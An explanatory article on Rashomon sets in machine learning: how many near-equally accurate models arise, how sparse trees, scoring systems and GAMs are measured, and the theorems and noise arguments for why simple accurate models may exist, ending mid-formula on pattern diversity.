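# Sparse models in the Rashomon set: how simpler, equally accurate models are found and whether simplicity helps people understand them

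## What is a Rashomon set, and what makes a model in it sparse?

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that predict about equally well on the same data. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a stated distance of the lowest error. It may include both enormous formulas and sparse models, which are small enough to print on one page. The difference in size matters most where models inform decisions about people, as in lending, bail and medicine.

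Here, a model is a rule that takes facts about a case, called features, such as age or income, and returns a prediction. A computer finds the rule by searching a model class, which is the collection of models the analyst allows, such as all decision trees of depth five. It looks for a model with a low training loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions on the cases used to fit the model. For yes-or-no predictions, the loss is often the share of cases the model gets wrong.

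Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on cases the analyst kept out of the search, and it is a better guide than training loss to performance on new cases. A model can have low training loss but poor test accuracy. A tree with a separate leaf for nearly every training case makes almost no training errors, but it may do badly on new cases because much of what it has captured is accidental. This is overfitting, and a larger model class leaves more room for it.

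### Breiman's Rashomon effect and Occam dilemma

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman was attacking his fellow statisticians' habit of assuming an equation for how nature produced the data, fitting it, and drawing conclusions about nature from the coefficients. That habit is hard to defend if many equations fit about equally well.

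Breiman's main example is a linear regression with 30 candidate variables, from which the analyst wants the best five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman printed three equations to show what such models might look like. Together they use 14 variables, and only one of these appears in two equations, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Each equation would lead an analyst to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

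Breiman saw the same thing in other model classes. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was reporting from experience and gave few details of the data, but later researchers have been able to measure the effect.

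In the same paper, Breiman made a contrasting claim, that simplicity and accuracy conflict in prediction. He named this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, which is usually read as favouring the simpler account. As evidence, he compared single decision trees with random forests, which grow many trees with some randomness in each and combine their votes. The forests had lower test error on all ten data sets. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition, from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer data set, and only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

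He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. He thought this would resolve the dilemma, because the goal is accurate information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and a model need not be simple to supply that. He illustrated the point with records of 155 hepatitis patients and 19 variables. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, had an error of 17.4% and singled out variables 7 and 11. A random forest had an error of 12.3% and singled out variables 12 and 17.

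In that example, Breiman's logistic regression was more accurate with one variable than with all 19, which counts against the dilemma. Using variable 12 alone, its error was 15.7%. The forest still had a lower error, but the difference is about five of the 155 patients.

The comparison is also limited because the single trees came from CART, a method that Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, which adds one split at a time and does not go back to improve earlier ones. A better tree of the same size may therefore exist even when CART does poorly. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's idea of "simple" plausibly included only linear models and CART trees.

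### The set, the tolerance and the ratio

Breiman gave no formula for the effect. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, supplied one that others have since adopted with small changes. Write F for the model class, L(f) for the training loss of a model f, and L₀ for the lowest loss that any model in F reaches. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L₀ + ε }

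where ε is the tolerance (Semenova and colleagues write θ). If the best model gets 19% of cases wrong and ε is 0.02, every model that gets at most 21% wrong is a member.

Researchers choose the tolerance, ε, because the mathematics does not fix its value. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, set ε at 0.1 for decision trees that predict whether a person has a job. Their best tree was right in about 78% of cases, so a tree that was right in about 68% counted as comparable. Readers therefore need to know ε to interpret a claim that a Rashomon set is large.

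The Rashomon ratio measures size relative to the model class:

Rashomon ratio = (size of R(ε)) / (size of F)

Size is the number of models when the class is finite. Parikh (2026) explains in *Why are there many equally good models?* that size is a volume for a continuous class, such as linear models with real-valued coefficients. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 when the tolerance is loose enough to include every model in the class.

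A Rashomon set can be huge even when the ratio is tiny. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) quote a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four on 20 yes-or-no features. If a billion of those trees were good, the ratio would be roughly one in eight billion.

Researchers vary the definition in a few other ways.

- **The benchmark.** *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures the tolerance from a reference model chosen in advance, which could be a flowchart already in use in an emergency room, instead of from the best model in the class.
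- **The data.** Semenova and colleagues use training loss, while Frohnapfel and colleagues use accuracy on test cases.
- **The models within reach.** For neural networks nobody can list the whole set, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) works with the near-best models among those actually trained, under the name "empirical Rashomon set". Semenova and colleagues use that phrase for something else, namely the full set as measured on training data.
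- **Duplicates.** Two trees with different questions may give identical predictions for everyone. The ratio above counts both. Semenova and colleagues also define a "pattern" ratio that counts them once.

### How to count the size of a model

Sparsity is smallness, and the unit depends on the model class. Take a lender who wants to predict default.

A decision tree checks one condition at a time, and each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Suppose the tree first checks whether the applicant missed a payment last year. If so, it checks whether income is below 30,000; otherwise, it checks whether debts exceed half of income. This tree has three conditions and four leaves, and its size is usually measured by the number of leaves.

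A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, read from the top until one applies. This one has two rules and a fallback: "If the applicant missed three or more payments, predict default; otherwise, if debts exceed half of income, predict default; otherwise predict repayment." Heile and colleagues treat a rule list as a tree in which every split has a leaf on at least one side, so this example has three leaves.

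In a scoring system, each feature carries a small whole number of points. A lender's system might give 2 points for a missed payment, 1 for debts above half of income and −1 for an account older than ten years, and predict default when the total is 2 or more. An applicant with a missed payment and an old account scores 1, so the system predicts repayment. The model's size is its number of non-zero coefficients, which is three here regardless of how many features the lender has on file.

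A generalized additive model, or GAM, applies a separate curve or step function to each feature and adds up the results. For example, age might contribute 0.8 below 25, 0.3 from 25 to 40 and nothing above that, while debt contributes nothing below 30% of income, 0.6 from 30% to 60% and 1.1 above that. A 23-year-old with debts at 45% of income gets 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and a fixed formula turns that total into a probability of default. This GAM has two features and four steps, which are the points where a contribution changes. Unlike in a linear model, the predicted risk can fall with age and then level off.

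Real examples are larger but still fit on a page. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows a tree with 7 leaves and a GAM with 11 features, both for loan data with 23 features from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Both counts are small, but leaves and features are different units, so you can't tell from them which model a loan officer would find easier to follow.

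Sparsity is also narrower than interpretability. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat sparsity as usually part of what makes a model understandable on tabular data, where each column has its own meaning. It generally isn't for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be sparse but no easier to understand.

### A sparse model is not an explanation of another model

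A bank can use a small tree either to explain another model or to make decisions. Suppose the bank decides loans with a forest of 500 trees, and an analyst fits a four-leaf tree to imitate the forest's outputs. That tree is a post hoc explanation of a black-box model. The bank still uses the forest to decide, so wherever the two disagree, the tree describes a decision the bank did not make. If the bank instead fits a four-leaf tree to the loan outcomes and uses it to decide, the tree is the model, and an applicant who reads it sees the actual grounds for the decision.

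In the 2021 survey Rudin and colleagues put this difference into the fitting itself. An interpretable model comes from a search that minimises

average loss + C × interpretability penalty

where the penalty might be the number of leaves and C sets how heavily it weighs against errors. The search may also impose hard limits, such as a maximum depth. A post hoc method leaves the black-box model as it was and adds a second model beside it.

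Their warning case is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so outsiders could study only an approximation. The news organisation ProPublica built one in which race was an important variable and, according to the survey, wrongly inferred that race was important to COMPAS itself. The survey describes COMPAS's actual dependence on race as still unclear.

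FICO released its loan data for a contest in explaining black-box models after the fact. The researchers fitted the 7-leaf tree and the 11-feature GAM directly to the loan outcomes, so neither is an explanation of another model.

### Loss alone, or loss plus a size penalty

Researchers use the name "Rashomon set" for two different collections. The formula given earlier looks at loss alone. Work on decision trees usually adds a penalty for size, as Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) do in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. For a tree t and n training cases they compute

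cost(t) = errors(t) / n + λ × leaves(t)

where λ is the leaf penalty. Typically, a tree belongs to the set if its cost is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest cost of any tree. The tolerance is now a proportion of the best cost, where before it was a fixed amount of loss. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) uses the same cost and the same kind of limit. Heile and colleagues do too, except that they state the penalty in errors per leaf, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

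In a small example with three candidate trees, 1,000 training cases and a leaf penalty of 0.02, each leaf adds the same penalty as 20 errors.

| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Accuracy on the training cases | Cost, in errors | Loss alone, ε = 0.02 (limit 210 errors) | Loss plus penalty, ε = 0.03 (limit 278.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 190 | 81.0% | 190 + 160 = 350 | in | out |
| B | 4 | 195 | 80.5% | 195 + 80 = 275 | in | in |
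| C | 3 | 210 | 79.0% | 210 + 60 = 270 | in | in |

On loss alone, tree A is the benchmark because it is the most accurate, and all three trees are in the Rashomon set. With the penalty, C becomes the benchmark and A falls far outside the set. A makes five fewer errors than B, but its four extra leaves add 80 to the penalty. The tolerance would have to rise to about 30% to include A.

So models in the Rashomon set are not always equally accurate. For example, a tree with a single leaf, which predicts the same outcome for everybody, might be wrong in 258 cases. Its penalised error would be 278, just under the limit, so it would join the penalised set with an accuracy of 74.2%, while A, with an accuracy of 81.0%, would stay out.

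There are still good reasons for the penalty. Suppose we split a leaf of tree B in two and give both halves the same prediction. The new tree makes no new errors, so on loss alone it also belongs to the set, which fills up with padded copies. With the penalty, that copy has a penalized loss of 295 and is excluded. The penalty also discourages overfitting and helps make the search feasible, since finding even one best tree is computationally hard. The set can still be vast. On the COMPAS data, with a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues report 10¹² trees.

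How far the two collections differ depends on λ. If the leaf penalty is lowered to 0.001, or one error per leaf, the costs of A, B and C become 198, 199 and 213, so a 3% tolerance admits A and B but excludes C. Frohnapfel and colleagues define their set by test accuracy, then add a leaf penalty for a comparison with the software of Xin and colleagues. They remark that this "slightly changes the Rashomon set", though the change is not slight in the three-tree example. *Falling Trees* (2026) notes that Rashomon sets based on different objectives are difficult to compare directly. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* combines the two approaches by applying a fixed tolerance to a penalised cost.

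The definition of a Rashomon set affects what we learn from finding sparse models in it. If the set is defined by loss alone, finding a tree with four leaves shows that four leaves are enough to come close to the best loss on that data. If the definition also penalises size, it favours small trees by construction, so finding them is unsurprising, and readers need the error counts to know how much accuracy is lost by keeping the trees small.

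## When can a simple and accurate model be expected to exist before anyone has found it?

Finding the most accurate sparse model is usually NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. An analyst who already has a good random forest may see little point in a long search that could find nothing. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), the later version of their 2019 study, Semenova, Rudin and Parr asked whether anything could justify the search in advance. They define the Rashomon set by loss alone and argue that a large one probably contains a simple model, much as a large crowd probably contains someone left-handed.

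The crowd argument works because left-handed people are spread through the population. The same argument applies to models only if simple models are spread through the complex ones in a similar way, and most of the mathematics is about defining "spread" precisely.

The theorems compare a complex model class, F₂, with a simple class inside it, F₁. F₂ could be all linear models with real-valued coefficients, and F₁ the scoring systems among them. L(f) is again the training loss of a model f. The model's true loss, T(f), is its average loss over the whole population that the training cases come from, and nobody can compute it. The true Rashomon set contains every model in F₂ whose true loss is within ε of the lowest true loss in F₂.

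### One simple model in the true Rashomon set

Theorem 5 of the paper assumes that at least one simple model, call it g, belongs to the true Rashomon set. Nobody needs to know which model it is. The analyst searches the simple class and takes the model s with the lowest training loss. If c is the complex model with the lowest true loss, then with probability at least 1 − α

T(c) − b√((ln|F₁| + ln(2/α)) / 2n) ≤ L(s) ≤ T(c) + ε + b√(ln(1/α) / 2n)

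where n is the number of training cases, |F₁| is the number of simple models and b is the largest possible loss on one case, which is 1 when the loss counts errors.

The right-hand side comes from g, whose true loss is at most T(c) + ε by assumption. Its training loss is an average over n random cases, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can differ from its expected value, limits how much g's training loss can exceed its true loss. Since s has the lowest training loss of all simple models, its training loss is no higher than g's.

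The left-hand side includes an allowance for luck, because the analyst picked s for doing best on the training cases, and the best of many models tends to look better on those cases than it really is. The allowance grows only with the logarithm of the number of simple models.

Suppose there are 10,000 training cases and 100,000 simple models, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01. If the best complex model is wrong in 20% of all cases, the formula gives a training error for s between 17.1% and 23.5%. Its error on new cases could be 2.9 percentage points higher.

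The theorem is useful to an analyst who is willing to search only the simple class, because a simple model that performs well on the population will also perform well on the sample. But the theorem assumes that such a model exists, so it gives no reason to expect one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption, because it concerns true loss.

### Simple models scattered at random

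In Theorem 6 the simple model gets into the Rashomon set by chance. The theorem treats F₁ as a random sample from F₂, drawn before anyone looks at the data. If r is the true Rashomon ratio, one draw misses the Rashomon set with probability 1 − r, and all the draws miss it with probability at most (1 − r)^|F₁|. To keep that below α, the ratio has to satisfy

r ≥ 1 − α^(1/|F₁|)

Theorem 5 then applies. The overall probability is at least (1 − α)², because the draw of models and the draw of data must both be favorable. For an overall probability of 99%, the ratio must be at least 0.53% for a class of 1,000 simple models and at least 0.0053% for a class of 100,000.

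In practice, nobody builds a simple class by random sampling. A random sample of forests would be a short list of forests, each as hard to read as any other. Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial, but argue that some simple classes may be spread through a complex class about as evenly as a random sample would be.

In *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, Coupkova and Boutin (2024) extend both theorems to infinite classes and ask when drawing a few classifiers at random and keeping the best is enough. In one example, two bell-shaped groups of points lie on a line, with means five standard deviations apart. About 58% of the possible linear classifiers come within 0.05 of the lowest error, so seven random draws almost certainly include one of them. With ten features, the share can fall to about 0.1%, and the same formula then gives about 4,600 draws.

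### Measured ratios on 38 data sets

Semenova and colleagues estimated the ratio on 38 classification data sets from the public UCI repository. Their complex class contained every model that five algorithms can produce: logistic regression, CART, random forests, gradient boosted trees (many trees added up, each correcting the ones before) and support vector machines with curved boundaries. They could not measure the Rashomon set of this class, so they used decision trees of depth seven as a stand-in.

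They divided each data set into five or ten folds, used each fold in turn as test data, and sampled 250,000 trees per fold. A tree qualified if its training error was at most 5 percentage points above the lowest error any of the five algorithms reached. The paper calls ratios of about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent large, and ratios of 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less small. By those labels, 15 data sets have large ratios, seven fall in between, and 16 have small ratios, 13 of which were too small to measure.

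The sampling method explains why even the "large" ratios are tiny. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and each leaf can predict yes or no. The researchers chose the splits at random but used the training data to set the predictions in the leaves. To correct for this, they weighted each qualifying tree by (1/2)¹²⁸, or about 2.94 × 10⁻³⁹, the chance of picking the same predictions at random. The highest possible ratio is therefore 2.94 × 10⁻³⁷ percent, which occurs when every sampled tree qualifies. Three data sets, including one on credit card default, have exactly that ratio.

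Dividing the reported ratios by this ceiling gives the share of sampled trees that qualified, which is easier to interpret. The paper does not give these shares.

| Data set | Reported ratio | Share of sampled trees that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 2.94 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 100% |
| Voting | 2.22 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 75% |
| Mammographic Masses | 1.37 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 47% |
| MNIST, handwritten 0 versus 1 | 1.07 × 10⁻³⁸ % | 3.6% |
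| Banknote | 8.95 × 10⁻⁴¹ % | 0.03% |
| MNIST, handwritten 4 versus 9 | below 1.18 × 10⁻⁴² % | none found |

On the credit card data, a tree that splits on randomly chosen conditions can still come within five points of the best algorithm. This could happen if predicting the more common outcome for everyone already came that close, because a tree whose leaves each predict the most common outcome among their training cases does at least as well on the training data.

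The reported ratios can also be put into Theorem 6, though the paper does not make this calculation either. For small r, the theorem requires about ln(1/α)/r simple models. An overall probability of 99% means α ≈ 0.005, so ln(1/α) ≈ 5.3. A ratio of 10⁻³⁷ percent is 10⁻³⁹ as a fraction, so the theorem requires about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models. Even at the ceiling, it requires 1.8 × 10³⁹.

No class of small trees is nearly large enough. A formula from *In Pursuit of Simplicity* (Semenova, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that develops the 2022 paper, gives about 1.9 × 10¹¹ full trees of depth three on 20 yes-or-no features, which is too few by a factor of more than 10²⁷.

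The sampling behind this result undercounts good trees, because a leaf that no training case reaches can predict either outcome without changing the training loss, but the method counts only one of the two resulting trees. The real ratios are therefore higher, perhaps much higher on small data sets. The ratio also depends heavily on the model class. For trees of depth four, Semenova reports ratios between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻¹⁴. On the COMPAS data the ratio is 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, based on 19,859 good trees, and Theorem 6 would still require about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ simple models. The random-sample argument therefore does not explain why simple models should exist on these data sets.

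### What the ratio measures

Learning theory already has several measures of complexity, and the Rashomon ratio differs from them in counting good models on a particular data set.

- **VC dimension** is the largest number of points that a model class can label in every possible way. It takes no account of the data at hand.
- **The margin** is the gap between a classifier's boundary and the nearest cases on each side, so it concerns one model and a few cases.
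- **Rademacher complexity** is a measure of how well a class can fit random labels. Having many similar models does not raise it, whereas it does raise the ratio.

Semenova and colleagues construct pairs of data sets with the same margin but very different Rashomon ratios, and do the same for local Rademacher complexity.

A high ratio does not always mean the problem is easy. The paper shows that in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients, the ratio depends only on the features. If an analyst replaced the outcomes with random numbers, the ratio would stay the same, but no model would predict well.

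The ratio can also change for reasons that have little to do with simple models. Adding irrelevant features lowers it, because the class grows faster than the number of good trees, while adding copies of useful features raises it. On a breast cancer data set with 30 features, the ratio rose as the researchers removed the least relevant ones, peaked when about six remained, and then fell. Coupkova and Boutin point out that for an infinite class, the ratio also depends on how much weight researchers give each part of the class, a choice they consider largely arbitrary.

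### A simple model near every good one

Theorem 7 relies on the distance between models instead of a random draw. This distance, written ‖f − h‖, is small when f and h give similar predictions. The theorem uses the Rashomon set on the training data, so it no longer assumes anything about true loss. It makes two assumptions.

The first condition is that the loss is smooth, so models close to each other have similar losses. The losses of models f and h on any case differ by at most K‖f − h‖, for some fixed number K. The second is that the simple class approximates the good complex models, meaning that every model in the Rashomon set of F₂ has a simple model within distance δ.

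The theorem measures the size of the Rashomon set by its packing number, B, which is the largest number of models one can pick from the set so that any two are more than 2δ apart. It shows that the set contains at least B different simple models. With high probability, the training losses of these models are also close to their true losses, within a margin that shrinks as the Rademacher complexity of the simple class decreases.

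The proof starts with B models that are all more than 2δ apart from each other. Each has a simple neighbour within δ. No two of them can share a neighbour, because they would then be at most 2δ apart, so there are at least B different simple neighbours.

The published proof has a small gap at the end, where it concludes that the neighbours belong to the Rashomon set. A model at the edge of the set may have a simple neighbour whose loss is up to Kδ higher, which would put that neighbour outside the set. Picking the B models from a smaller set, with tolerance ε − Kδ, closes the gap. For example, if ε is 0.05 and Kδ is 0.01, each of the B models must have a loss within 0.04 of the best model's.

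A more serious problem is that the second assumption, combined with smoothness, can guarantee an accurate simple model however small the Rashomon set is. The best complex model belongs to the Rashomon set, so by assumption it has a simple neighbour within δ. By smoothness, that neighbour's loss is at most L₀ + Kδ, so the neighbour is accurate enough if Kδ is no larger than ε. A larger Rashomon set adds more simple models.

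The size of the Rashomon set can matter in a different version of the argument. Suppose simple models are more thinly spread, so that each complex model has a simple one only within some larger distance D. The best model's simple neighbour may then be inaccurate. But if the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of radius D, meaning every model within D of some centre, the centre's simple neighbour lies inside the ball and is therefore accurate. Rudin makes this version of the argument in the 2025 paper on Breiman, with balls of functions that each contain a simpler function.

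This version requires a Rashomon set that is wide enough, but the ratio measures only volume. In two dimensions, a strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide has the same area as a square with sides of 10, but the square can hold a circle of radius 5, while the strip can hold only one of radius 0.5. Rudin is suitably cautious, writing that many good models exist, "perhaps including at least one ball".

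Semenova's dissertation illustrates two other ways the argument can fail. The simple functions may be clustered in a part of F₂ far from the Rashomon set, or the loss may change abruptly, so that models close to a good one perform poorly.

The 2022 paper cites results from approximation theory as evidence that simple classes do approximate complex ones. One result is that piecewise constant functions with N pieces, the form a decision tree has, can approximate smooth functions of d features with an error at most proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving that bound takes 2^d times as many pieces, which is twice as many for one feature, 1,024 times as many for ten and about a million times as many for 20.

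The theorem supports the claim that big trees can approximate smooth functions, but it guarantees very little about a tree with ten leaves. Small trees may still do well when the outcome depends on only a few features, or when rough predictions are good enough. Whether they do well on lending or bail data has to be tested.

### Running several algorithms and comparing them

In the experiment on the 38 data sets, wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms' training accuracies were within about 5 points of each other, and test accuracy was within about 5 points of training accuracy. The researchers took this as support for the theory because the five included the two methods they counted as simple, logistic regression and CART.

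Part of this agreement is to be expected from how the ratio was measured. On the mammography data, nearly half of all trees with random splits come within five points of the best result, so CART, which chooses its splits to fit the data, should come that close too.

Semenova and colleagues draw a practical test from the pattern. The analyst runs several standard algorithms, which takes much less computation than measuring a Rashomon ratio. If the algorithms all reach similar accuracy and generalize to test data, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a sparse model is probably worthwhile. If the accuracies differ, Semenova and colleagues suggest that the analyst might choose a more complex model class that performs better without overfitting.

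The experiment showed that algorithms reach similar accuracies when the ratio is large, but the test requires the analyst to infer a large ratio from similar accuracies. That inference fails on the Banknote data and on the task of telling a handwritten 4 from a 9, where all five algorithms did well even though the ratios were among the small ones. The researchers suggest that plentiful data or the quality of the features may explain such cases. On other data sets with small ratios, such as Monks-2 and Eye State, the algorithms' accuracies differed widely.

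These exceptions are a bigger problem for the ratio than for the search for simple models, because an analyst wants a simple model and has no use for a large ratio in itself. If a single tree or a logistic regression has matched the forest's accuracy, the analyst already has a model from a simpler class, whatever the ratio is.

A model that counts as simple may still be too big to read. The experiment counted logistic regression and CART as simple because of the kind of model they produce, and it set no fixed limit on the number of leaves or coefficients. A logistic regression on the digit images can use all 784 pixels. Similar accuracy is therefore a good reason to look for a model small enough to read, but it doesn't show that one exists.

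The test can also lead an analyst to give up too early, because CART can miss the best tree of its size. If CART is less accurate than the forest, that is only weak evidence that no small tree can match the forest.

Even this test requires fitting several models. Semenova and colleagues also looked for a way to tell, before running any algorithm, whether a simple and accurate model is likely to exist. Their main candidate is noise in the data.

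## Why would noise in the outcome favour simple models?

Some outcomes are uncertain even when all the recorded facts are known. Two people of the same age, with the same charge and the same number of prior arrests, may leave prison on the same day, and one may commit a crime within two years while the other does not. If 30% of people with that record reoffend, a model that uses only the record can do no better than predict "no" for all of them and be wrong about 30%. Researchers call this unexplained variation noise, and it affects predictions of loan default in much the same way.

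Other problems are nearly deterministic. Almost everyone will agree that a clear photograph of a chair shows a chair, so a classifier that gets it wrong has failed to use information in the picture.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise helps explain why simple models often match complex ones in criminal justice, lending and medicine. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, co-author Rudin explained the intuition that noise makes it statistically harder to tell simple models from complex ones.

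### What random flips do to a model's error

The simplest mathematical version of noise starts from a clean data set and flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ, which is below one half. A flip turns a correct prediction into an error, and an error into a correct prediction. If T(f) is a model's true error before the flips, its error afterwards is

(1 − 2ρ) × T(f) + ρ

Suppose model A is wrong in 10% of cases and model B in 14%. With ρ = 0.2, their errors rise to 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, so with a tolerance of 3 points, B is outside the Rashomon set before the flips and inside it afterwards.

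Theorem 8 of the 2022 paper by Semenova and colleagues states that the true Rashomon set loses no members when outcomes flip at random. The formula above, from the appendix of the 2023 paper, shows that flips raise expected error more for better models. A tolerance of ε on the noisy data therefore admits the same models as a tolerance of ε/(1 − 2ρ) on the clean data. At ρ = 0.25 the tolerance in effect doubles, and the set grows if the class contains any models in the extra range. In the 2022 paper, Semenova and colleagues were cautious about whether the set gains members, because they took the expected increase in error to be the same for every model.

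The smaller gap is also harder to detect. If A and B disagree on 10% of cases, an analyst needs about 250 test cases for the gap to reach twice its standard error without the flips, and about 690 with them. A is still the better model, because random flips of this kind never change which of two models has the lower true error.

### From noise to a higher Rashomon ratio

The 2023 paper's main argument has four steps.

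First, noise increases the variance of the loss. Each case contributes a loss of 0 or 1, so a model that is wrong in a share T of cases has a loss variance of T(1 − T). For model A, noise raises this variance from 0.09 to about 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove similar results for flips whose probability depends on the features, and for two groups of cases with bell-shaped distributions that move closer together.

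Second, higher variance allows worse generalization. If M is the number of models in the true Rashomon set and v is the largest loss variance among them, then with probability at least 1 − α every model in the set satisfies

T(f) − L(f) ≤ (2/3n) ln(M/α) + √((2v/n) ln(M/α))

where L(f) is again the training loss. With 10,000 training cases, a million models and α = 0.01, raising v from 0.09 to 0.19 moves this limit from 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points. It is only an upper limit, so a higher value permits more overfitting without proving that any occurs. The effect also runs out. A model that is wrong in 30% of cases already has a variance of 0.21, and the maximum is 0.25.

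Third, the analyst notices the overfitting and chooses a simpler model class. The researchers simulated this with CART on four data sets, flipping up to 25% of outcomes and repeating each noise level 25 times. As noise increased, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened for trees of fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. The gaps were around one percentage point or less on the three large data sets, including COMPAS (6,907 cases), and tens of points on Monks 1 (124 cases).

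Fourth, the simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, because the number of possible trees grows much faster with depth than the number of good ones. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 42 trees of depth at most one, 14,442 of depth at most two and about 1.08 billion of depth at most three. To keep the ratio level, the number of good trees would have to grow about 340-fold when the maximum depth rises from one to two, and about 75,000-fold when it rises from two to three. On 14 data sets, the ratio fell as the maximum depth rose from one to seven. On six other data sets or variants, the pattern ratio for linear models also fell as the number of non-zero coefficients rose from one to four.

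They also prove the fourth step for full trees, under conditions they say are typically satisfied. One is that in every good tree, each leaf gets at least εn more training cases right than wrong. This is hard to satisfy on noisy data. A tree that is wrong in 30% of cases gets only 0.4n more cases right than wrong across all its leaves. With ε = 0.03, at most 13 leaves can meet the requirement, so a full tree of depth four, which has 16 leaves, cannot satisfy the condition.

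### Does a higher ratio mean the small class is good enough?

The third step is a human decision, and analysts may decide otherwise. According to the paper's introduction, practitioners often use complicated black-box models even on noisy data. An analyst can also reduce overfitting without producing a readable model. In a second simulation, cross-validation selected fewer trees for a boosted model as noise rose, but still dozens on average.

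The fourth step is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio compares each model only with the best one in its own class. The smallest class of trees, for example, has two members, one that predicts "yes" for everybody and one that predicts "no". If 52% of the outcomes are "yes", the two models are wrong in 48% and 52% of cases. With ε = 0.05, both belong to the Rashomon set, so the ratio is 1 even though neither model is useful.

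Shrinking the class doesn't create good models either, because every tree of depth three is already in the class of trees of depth at most seven. If the best loss is the same in both classes, the restriction removes some good trees and far more bad ones, so the ratio rises, even on clean data.

The analyst can tell that the small class is good enough from the validation accuracy in the third step, whatever the ratio. Semenova and colleagues use the higher ratio to suggest that a still simpler model may exist. For this they rely on the existence arguments of the 2022 paper, with all their conditions.

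### Noise in the features

For ridge regression, the researchers prove a link between noise and the ratio that needs no decision by an analyst. Ridge regression chooses coefficients to minimise

average squared error + C × (sum of squared coefficients)

Suppose we add independent random noise with mean zero and variance s² to every feature value. Each prediction then shifts by a random amount, and the average squared error rises by s² times the sum of squared coefficients. This has the same effect as raising the penalty on that sum from C to C + s².

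The Rashomon ratio rises as a result (Theorem 7 of the 2023 paper). For one feature of variance 1, with the tolerance and the largest allowed loss fixed, the ratio is proportional to √(C/(1 + C)). For example, adding noise of variance 0.4 raises C from 0.1 to 0.5, which nearly doubles the ratio.

This result is about noise in the features. Noise in the outcome would not change the ridge ratio, because that ratio does not depend on the outcomes. Ridge regression also shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, so a model with 30 features still has 30 afterwards. The model is simpler in that its coefficients are smaller, but this does not make it easier to read.

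Conjecture 9 of the 2022 paper concerns two overlapping groups. Imagine that each person has a single score, that the scores of people who repay their loans follow a bell curve centred on 1, and that those of people who default follow one centred on 6. The groups are equally large, and both curves have standard deviation σ. A model is a cut-off: it predicts default for every score above it. The best cut-off is 3.5, halfway between the centres, and the size of the Rashomon set is the width of the range of cut-offs that do nearly as well. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points of error, the arithmetic gives these ranges:

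| σ | Lowest possible error | Cut-offs in the Rashomon set | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost 0% | 1.26 to 5.74 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.21 to 4.79 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 3.7% | 2.34 to 4.66 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 10.6% | 2.14 to 4.86 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20.2% | 1.45 to 5.55 | 4.1 |

When the groups are far apart, almost any cut-off between them works. The choice matters most when they overlap moderately, and when they overlap heavily, every reasonable cut-off is about equally poor. Semenova and colleagues conjecture that the Rashomon set keeps growing once σ exceeds the distance between the centres divided by 2√2, which is about 1.77 here. They checked this numerically but have not proved it. They also found large Rashomon ratios in both clean and noisy real data, so a large set is not a sign of noise.

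They suggest that recidivism data resemble the overlapping case, because many small random events add up over the months after release, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. This is plausible, but every model in the example is a single cut-off, so a wider range of cut-offs contains more models but no simpler ones.

### Pattern diversity

The 2023 paper also offers a shorter argument, in which the analyst does not change the model class at all. It uses a measure called pattern diversity. A model's pattern is the list of predictions it makes for the training cases. To compute pattern diversity, we collect the distinct patterns that models in the Rashomon set produce, and take the average share of cases on which two of them differ:

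diversity = (1 / (n × P²)) × Σⱼ Σₖ H(pⱼ, pₖ)

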